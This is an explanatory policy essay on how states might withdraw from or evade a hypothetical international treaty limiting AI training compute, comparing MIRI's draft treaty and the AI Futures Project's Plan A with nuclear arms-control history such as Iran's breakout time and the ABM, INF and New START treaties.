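# Leaving an AI treaty: withdrawal, breakout time and agreed responses

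## Limits on AI development and what it means to leave them

Under an international agreement to limit AI development, governments would promise to keep AI systems below a certain level of power and let one another check that they were doing so. Its supporters are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which they fear nobody could control. No such treaty is in force, but governments have decades of experience with comparable ones, above all on nuclear weapons, and some parties have withdrawn from those. Whoever drafts an AI agreement therefore has to plan for withdrawal before anyone signs. To do that, they need some idea of what the agreement would forbid, because a state that left would be free to do those things again.

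### Compute, chips and the frontier

A treaty can limit AI development mainly by limiting compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. In training, a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system does well on a huge store of examples. Running the finished system to answer questions or do work is called inference. Most of the compute for both comes from specialised chips in data centres. Unlike ideas, chips are physical objects that inspectors can examine. They are also expensive and use a lot of power, and very few companies can make them.

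The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If all eight billion people alive did one operation every second, they would need about four million years to reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). That is a modest run by the industry's standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, notes in the *Summary* of its treaty proposal that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first.

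Drafters usually measure chips against the H100, a processor that NVIDIA sells for AI work, and convert every other chip into H100-equivalents. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 can do very roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make a cluster that a well-funded university lab might own. At half its peak speed, that cluster would need about two weeks to do 10^22 FLOP and about four years to do 10^24.

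A frontier system is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. A system loses this label as better ones are built. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but is far behind now.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would make the agreement first, and other countries would join later. The two founders would sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and a technical body under it would carry out inspections.

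The draft centres on a training limit, the amount of compute or level of capability above which an agreement forbids training. Anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report its code, data and expected FLOP to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. The inspectors' body can pause the run if the results look alarming. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that refines an existing model. The technical body may authorise exceptions for narrow safety or medical purposes.

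These ceilings are low enough to forbid a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. A limit on capability would target the danger more directly, but developers can measure a capability only once the system exists, and by then the harm may be done. Compute is a cruder measure, but inspectors can check it in advance. The draft tries to keep the compute limits in line with capability by having the technical body test new models and adjust the FLOP thresholds when the results justify it.

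A training limit does little if inspectors don't know where the chips are. The draft therefore covers existing chips, and requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to move into a monitored facility. Finding them all would be a large job for intelligence services and police. Scher and colleagues argue that it is worth doing even though new chips will soon outnumber the old, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips.

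Chip production is easier to watch. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's most critical machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands. The draft would require factories making AI chips to accept monitoring or close, and the technical body would have to approve every sale of advanced chips or the equipment to make them.

The most contentious part is the limit on research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they do it because better algorithms weaken any fixed FLOP ceiling. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a single invention can cut it by more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. If the trend has held since DeepSeek-R1 came out, a developer could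 match that model today with roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what the draft forbids. The draft therefore restricts work on training methods that would greatly raise capability or reduce the compute needed to reach it. It also restricts work on more efficient chips and on distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites. The 16-chip rule depends on the restriction on distributed training, because a single cluster under the threshold would take years to reach the banned amount of compute, but a few hundred working together would not.

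It is less clear how inspectors would verify these limits than how they would verify limits on chips. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These methods may catch a large programme but seem much less likely to catch six people with a good idea. Those people would still know what they had learned if their government later left the treaty.

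The draft agreement lets existing chips go on running existing AI systems so that the world keeps the benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes the breakout time too short. Breakout time is how long a state would need to get from what the agreement allows to the forbidden capability. If the parties instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because they trust strong verification and political will to make up for it. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action against facilities building superintelligence. It also asks for 12 months' notice from a state that wants to withdraw.

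### Plan A

The other proposal is looser and is written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not forecast it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

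The MIRI draft would hold everyone under a fixed ceiling, potentially for decades, while Plan A would let development continue. Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen, whom Axios names as one of its authors, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan also includes a pause in frontier research, which Semafor describes as temporary, to give the industry time to build scaffolding around safe development. The two countries would therefore have to agree on how to stop and how to restart. A threat to destroy compute backs the deal.

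If a state left under MIRI's ceiling, neither its engineers nor anyone else's would have done frontier training for years. Under Plan A, its engineers would have recent experience close to the frontier, so the state could probably move faster on leaving, but its rivals could also respond faster. During Plan A's pause, the state would be somewhere between the two, because training would have stopped but its engineers' skills would still be fresh.

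### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything like either of these. No binding international limit on frontier training exists, and the United States and China have so far set up only a way to discuss AI with each other.

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on the list of outcomes. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI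 safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The dialogue was due to meet in November, and an opinion article published on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave that as the plan. It suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That commitment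 restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit training. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke against global AI rules that day, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

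Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to secure during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The last, more general guardrail is that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four sets a numerical limit on training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Their support looks uncertain at best after Shenzhen.

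A government could leave any of these arrangements tomorrow without changing much. If it stopped answering the incident channel, it would be no freer to train AI models than it is today. Leaving becomes a serious problem only once an agreement actually limits AI development.

### Withdrawal, suspension, expiry and violation

A treaty limit can stop restraining a state in several legally distinct ways. In a lawful withdrawal, the state leaves under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets out the grounds and terms for leaving, and follows the rules until its notice period ends. In a suspension, it stops carrying out some or all of its obligations for a time but remains a party, and whether it may do so depends on its reasons. A treaty expires without any decision if it reaches its end date and the parties have not renewed it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the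 last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In a violation, the state breaks rules it still has a duty to follow, whether openly (breakout), in secret (sneak-out) or in steps too small to provoke a response (creep-out).

Whether a state withdraws lawfully or breaches the treaty can matter less to the other parties than one would expect, because a system trained the day after a lawful withdrawal is as capable, and so as threatening, as one trained in breach. The departing state keeps its chips and engineers. If the others go on observing the limit, it also has only to catch up with systems that are no longer advancing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A party that keeps to a treaty after the other side has left is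 in much the same position as the United States in that scenario.

A lawful withdrawal can even be harder to respond to than cheating, which gives the other parties a grievance and a reason for penalties. A state that has given its reasons and served its notice may have broken no rule, so unless the treaty already provides for that case, its former partners have to find some other ground for acting quickly. Late action may not help much. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires far more invasive inspection.

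Lawful exit gives other states warning, which secret cheating may not. The value of that warning depends on what the departing state is allowed to do before it leaves. If it can spend a 12-month notice period building data centres and hiring researchers within the rules, it may be closer to a forbidden system on the day it leaves than a state that inspectors caught in its first month of cheating.

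## Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out

Much of the vocabulary for getting past a treaty limit comes from the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In 1970 Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons but lets it run a civilian nuclear industry. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, are responsible for checking that its nuclear work stays civilian. The machines that make fuel for power stations can also make the core of a bomb, so other governments have spent two decades estimating how fast Iran could switch from making fuel to making a bomb. An AI agreement that left chips running existing models would raise the same question, because those chips can also train forbidden ones.

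*How Close Is Iran to the Bomb* (Samore, 2022) distinguishes three ways Iran might move toward a nuclear weapon. In a breakout, it would make weapons-grade uranium as fast as possible at plants that inspectors know about, hoping to finish before anyone intervened. In a sneak-out, it would use secret plants. In a creep-out, it would openly expand the known plants in steps too small to provoke a strong response.

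Iran has tried both sneak-out and creep-out. Around 1999 its leaders approved a secret plan to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, using uranium from a hidden plant inside a mountain near Qom. An exiled opposition group exposed other secret work in 2002, and Iran suspended most of the plan the next year. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed the mountain plant, Fordow. Given that record, Samore thought a new secret plant would probably be discovered before it could start operating, and he judged that Iran had turned to creep-out instead.

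### Calculating a nuclear breakout time

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Most power stations use fuel with 4 to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. To raise the share, engineers spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter U-235 from the rest. One centrifuge separates very little, so they link hundreds together. Iran's breakout time is how long its centrifuges would need to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb. It depends on how much enrichment work the bomb requires, how much work the centrifuges do in a year, and how enriched Iran's starting uranium already is.

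Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, set out the calculation in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written in 2015 as negotiators neared a deal with Iran. One bomb needs about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium (Samore uses 25 kg). Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU, and producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, 9,000 IR-1s would need 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months.

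The enrichment level of the starting stock strongly affects breakout time, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the first few percent. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is U-235. At 4.5% enrichment, it is one in 22, and about three quarters of the work is done. At 20%, about 90% of the work is done. Samore estimated that a bomb takes about 5,000 kg of natural uranium gas, 1,000 kg of gas at reactor grade, 200 kg at 20% or 60 kg at 60%.

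Heinonen's results show how the number of machines and the stock combine:

| IR-1 centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from uranium at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (all those installed in 2015) | about 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 9,000 (those running in 2015) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 (the number then expected under a deal) | about 9 months | 7 to 8 months, with only 500 kg in stock |

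The deal that Iran and six world powers reached later that year, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), cut the number of Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. It could keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 7,000 kg, and had to give up everything it had enriched to 20%.

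At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines need almost exactly twelve months to do 5,000 SWU. At 0.75 SWU they need about sixteen. Using the permitted 300 kg, roughly a third of what one bomb requires, would shorten either time somewhat. The official estimate of about a year is therefore reasonable but not very precise. The limit on better centrifuges mattered as much as the limit on the number of basic ones. The deal required Iran to dismantle about 1,000 IR-2m machines, each doing around 5 SWU a year. If they had kept running, Iran's capacity would have doubled and its breakout time would have fallen to about six months.

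### How a year became a week

Before the JCPOA, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. It rose to about a year while Iran complied with the deal. The United States left in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for nearly another year, while the European parties promised to continue the deal without the United States.

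In May 2019 Iran announced that it would exceed the limits one at a time, every two months, and would reverse each step if it got sanctions relief. At first it enriched only to 5% instead of 3.67%, and let its stock grow only a few hundred kilograms over the cap. In January 2021 it announced that it would go back to 20%. In April, after sabotage at its Natanz plant that many observers blamed on Israel, it announced that it would go to 60%. Britain, France and Germany threatened to use the JCPOA's mechanism for restoring sanctions automatically, but held back to avoid upsetting talks on reviving the deal.

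By March 2022 a US State Department official had said that Iran might need as little as one week to break out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Samore estimated a few weeks that August. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks in July 2024, DW reported, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week".

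The estimate barely changed in those three years, although Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew more than tenfold. Breakout time measures only how long it would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for the first bomb, so once it had fallen to about a week, governments could learn little from it about how much the threat was growing. American intelligence officials said in November 2024 that Iran's whole stock, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen bombs.

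Creeping worked for about six years. Samore had expected it to become harder to sustain as Iran approached weapons grade, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

### What the figure leaves out

A state with 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium still has to turn it into metal, shape the core, assemble the other parts and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association expected this to take several months or longer. A senior Israeli intelligence officer said in 2020 that it could take up to two years, though a test device might take less than a year. A government would also be rash to rely on a single untested bomb, and making enough uranium for several takes longer. Samore thought that in 2022 Iran could have made enough for its first bomb in weeks but would have needed a few months to make enough for a second. In the meantime other states would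 know what Iran was doing, and Iran would have no arsenal to deter them.

Breakout time therefore makes a state look closer to a usable weapon than it is. But it is also too reassuring in one way, because it covers only the state's declared plants. The Congressional Research Service thought Iran would probably use secret plants, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a breakout at declared ones.

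Only part of the breakout time is available for a response. Heinonen split breakout time into the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to hide one at a declared plant, inspectors would depend on laboratory analysis of samples from the site. The first results would take at least two months and a second round about one more, so he thought only three or four months would be left to act.

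Since the bombing, nobody outside Iran has been able to calculate its breakout time. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day of the first strikes. The IAEA doesn't know how much is left or where it is. It also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them.

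The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. In June, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined entrances to seal in the uranium. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The agency's head has said that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, since they wrecked much of its equipment, but they also ended the inspections that had made a good estimate of that time possible.

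### The three modes in AI

Suppose an agreement has moved all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, where they go on running existing models for customers. In an AI breakout, a government orders those data centres to drop their customers and start a forbidden training run. The chips are already in place, and existing models give the government a head start, as partly enriched uranium would for Iran, because engineers can continue training a finished model instead of starting again. Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, so a state that has made one dangerous system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Plan A, which lets the world's data centres keep growing while it restricts research, would also enlarge the stock of chips available for a breakout, which critics have compared to dry tinder.

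Creep-out can happen without a forbidden training run, because better algorithms make models trained just under the limit stronger every year. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen even before their draft agreement could come into force. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as they have historically, after three years a run at the limit would match one that used 27 times as much compute at the start.

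Small runs can add up too. Under the draft, nobody has to report a run under 10^22 FLOP. Ten runs just below that size, each refining the model from the run before, would together use almost 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for post-training. Drafters can deal with this by counting all the compute used on a model and its ancestors. Counting algorithmic gains is much harder, because two runs of the same size can produce very different systems.

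A hidden cluster would be the equivalent of Fordow, and the AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how dangerous one would be under Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could trace at least 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. It also estimates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, that AI would take more than a decade to improve itself enough to give China a decisive lead, meaning one too large for rivals to overcome.

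The estimate depends on hidden projects being short of compute. The AI Futures Project's scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research. In its modelling, a competent diversion effort that began a year before the deal would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4%, so the headline figure of 1.5% is pessimistic. The estimate also assumes that the agreement starts before AI systems do most AI research, and the AI Futures Project's members say the danger would be much greater if it started later.

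Critics have asked what would stop a secret team from finding the forbidden algorithms itself. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A would improve legal systems mainly by adding chips because, unlike chips, good algorithms leak to hidden projects. That answers the worry about leaks, but a secret team could still find the algorithms independently.

Another critic pointed out that by some estimates a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as one H100. A project with a million hidden chips would then have the hardware for about a million human-level minds, if it could find algorithms as efficient as the brain's. Nobody knows how to do that today, but it would be risky to assume that nobody will work it out within a decade. The AI Futures Project's members disagreed about hidden projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think other states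 would very probably detect a project of this size at some point.

Smuggling gives a rough check on the tracing estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a best guess of 660,000. That is more than the hidden project has in Plan A's story. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could declare them under an agreement. But the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom, so a claim to have found 98.5% of the world's chips would need much better records than outsiders have now.

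The decade is the time to a decisive lead, but breaking a training limit could take far less time. If 500,000 H100s could work on one run at half their peak speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in a little over an hour.

### Cases that do not fit neatly

A state that prepares while it serves out its notice is the hardest to classify. It could use the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period to build up within the rules and practise on training runs just under the limit, then start a run far above the limit when the notice expires. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, distinguished legal breakout, in which a state leaves its treaty commitments, from technical breakout, in which it gets the weapon before anyone can stop it. Here the legal breakout would happen on a date everyone knows, and the technical breakout could follow within weeks because the state would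 already have done most of the slow work.

None of the three modes covers the year of preparation, because the state passes no limit during it. The other parties have almost no time to respond if they wait until the notice period ends, but they have more than a year if they start at the announcement and are willing to act against a state that is still obeying the rules. The JCPOA had a slower version of the same problem. In its later years it would have let Iran install better centrifuges, and Samore calculated that by year 15 the breakout time would have fallen back to a couple of months without any violation.

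Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, falls between breakout and sneak-out. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still haven't visited, and the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An AI agreement could face the same problem if a government registered a data centre and then refused to admit inspectors. It would be safer to treat such a site as undeclared until inspectors have seen it, because registration doesn't show what its chips are doing.

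A state can also combine modes. Heinonen described how Iran might make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and enrich it further at a small secret one. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model up to the permitted limit in a monitored data centre, then continue training it on a hidden cluster. This would be harder to detect than the nuclear version, because inspectors who track uranium can notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. An agreement would therefore need security rules for model weights as well as for chips.

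### What each kind of monitoring catches

No single kind of monitoring covers all three modes. A study by the Washington Institute concluded that others would discover a breakout at Iran's declared sites almost immediately, but might discover one at secret sites late or never. The same should be true of declared and secret data centres.

| Monitoring | Breakout | Sneak-out | Creep-out |
|---|---|---|---|
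| Inspecting declared data centres and checking what their chips do | Yes, quickly | No | Partly: inspectors see the larger runs, but each may be legal |
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | No | Partly: it limits how many chips a secret project can have | No |
| Intelligence work, whistleblowers and searches of suspected sites | Rarely needed | Yes, but perhaps late | Partly |
| Testing the capabilities of new models | No | No | Yes, if developers submit them |
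| Interviewing researchers | Rarely needed | Partly | Yes, for new algorithms, if researchers are candid |

If inspectors lose access, the other parties should treat that alone as a warning, because a government planning a breakout would have good reason to shut inspectors out first. Samore expected a denial of access to provoke much the same reaction as the discovery of weapons-grade uranium.

Creep-out is different because it is often easy to see. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of 3.5% uranium gas below 7.5 tons. Heinonen noted that no IAEA report since then had shown the stock below that amount, yet the negotiations continued. After 2019 Iran announced many of its own steps in advance. The other governments knew about each step, but they hadn't decided how much was too much, and no single step seemed worth a crisis. An AI agreement could avoid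 some of this by setting a total in advance, in compute or in tested capability, at which a series of small steps counts as one large violation.

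## Why states have left arms control agreements since 2001

Since 2001, governments have left, suspended or let lapse nine arms control agreements. The United States left four of them. Russia left or suspended four, including one the United States had just left. Some small and medium-sized European countries that border Russia left one or both of the other two. Most of these governments gave notice and a reason, but the stated reason was not always the main one.

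### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. If neither country could block the other's retaliation, neither would gain by striking first, and both would have less reason to build more missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording that many arms control treaties share.

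President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited as extraordinary events the spread of long-range missiles to more states and the efforts of states and terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction. It contained no accusation against Russia. Bush argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War, which was over. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), issued the day the withdrawal took effect, he said the task was now to build defences against limited attacks.

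The treaty probably didn't stand in the way of that task. Acton (2021) pointed out in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that it allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, while the United States had since deployed only 44, in Alaska and California. Those interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests, none of them against a missile as fast as North Korea would need to reach the lower 48 states. Domestic politics explains part of the decision, because many Republicans had wanted a national missile defence since the 1980s and Bush had campaigned for one. Russia was also weak, so leaving seemed to carry little risk. An analyst at the Carnegie Moscow Center described Russia as neither an adversary nor a close partner for Washington at the time.

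*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001) accepted that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave the United States the right to leave, but called the decision a mistake and denied that it threatened Russia. In May 2002 Putin signed a new treaty cutting both countries' deployed warheads. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it would no longer observe START II, which had never come into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

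Analysts still disagree about how much harm the American exit from the ABM Treaty did. Acton blames it for arms races with Russia and China, citing a hypersonic glider that Russia first tested in about 2004 and has since deployed. In *The Folly of Limiting U.S. Missile Defenses for Nuclear Arms Control*, Costlow (2021) calls Russia's threats over missile defence hollow, because Russian officials warned that the end of the treaty would bring down the rest of arms control and then kept signing agreements. The record of the first ten years supports Costlow. Acton's case is stronger after that, but Soviet engineers had worked on gliders since the 1980s, so the American exit may have sped up the Russian programme rather than started it.

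### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year. In 1999 the parties agreed on an updated version with limits for each country, but NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia took its troops out of Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile NATO admitted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had never joined the treaty and so had no limits on the forces they could host.

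Putin cited both grievances, along with American plans for bases and missile defences in eastern Europe, and suspended Russia's participation from 12 December 2007 after 150 days' notice. The treaty had an article on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sharing data. The NATO countries continued to comply for almost four years, hoping Russia would return, and then stopped giving Russia data as well. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day. By then Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for more than a year and a half, so the withdrawal had little practical effect.

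### Three American exits, 2018 to 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA, the Iran nuclear deal, on 8 May 2018. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. The Senate had never approved it and it had no withdrawal clause or notice period, so one president could end American participation with an announcement. Trump objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

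The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 after a change of government, although the threat from Iran had not changed much. Trump had campaigned against the deal, and that spring he replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser, who favoured staying in it, with two men who wanted to leave. Britain, France and Germany stayed and set up a payments company to help European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year after the American exit.

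The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that such missiles would be in the air for less than ten minutes, which made Europeans fear a sudden strike on their leaders. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and later said the missile could fly only 480 km. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. NATO's other members agreed that Russia had broken it.

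The Obama administration had already accused Russia of cheating on the INF Treaty but stayed in, so the cheating does not explain why the United States left when it did. By 2018 American officials were also worried about China, which had never been a party. Anderson and Trachtenberg (2026), two American defence analysts, point out that China was developing and deploying the kind of missiles that the treaty forbade the United States to field. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia promised not to deploy its own missiles of this range unless the Americans did so first, and dropped that promise in August 2025.

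The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left that November, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. European members shared these complaints but stayed. They had more to lose, because most had no spy satellites, while the Americans could see more from space than from the treaty's aircraft. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to Washington. Russia was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021.

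### The test ban and New START

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000. In November 2023 Putin signed a law revoking that ratification, and said that Russia was only putting itself in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia did not have to give notice. It remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did. The American government criticised the decision but took no countermeasure. Many Western analysts saw the decision as a way to put pressure on the countries arming Ukraine.

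New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, ended more slowly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty by the five years it allowed. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to CEPA's *Little Hope for a New START*, Putin said NATO wanted to defeat Russia while also gaining access to its nuclear sites, but promised that Russia was not withdrawing and did not intend to enlarge its arsenal. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty and wanted British and French weapons taken into account. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors.

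Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and they seem to have largely done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". But an analysis for the Russian International Affairs Council said that without inspections or data exchanges, the treaty was reduced to good-faith commitments.

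In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally answered. In January, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he told the *New York Times*, "if it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports American objections that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not include China. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to a little over 600 warheads, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger, make cuts.

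Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. The American government has kept open the option of exceeding them. By September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Congress had funded reopening missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. Officials leading a review of American nuclear forces talked mainly about shorter-range weapons and did not say whether the long-range force would grow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to the missiles and bombers it already deploys.

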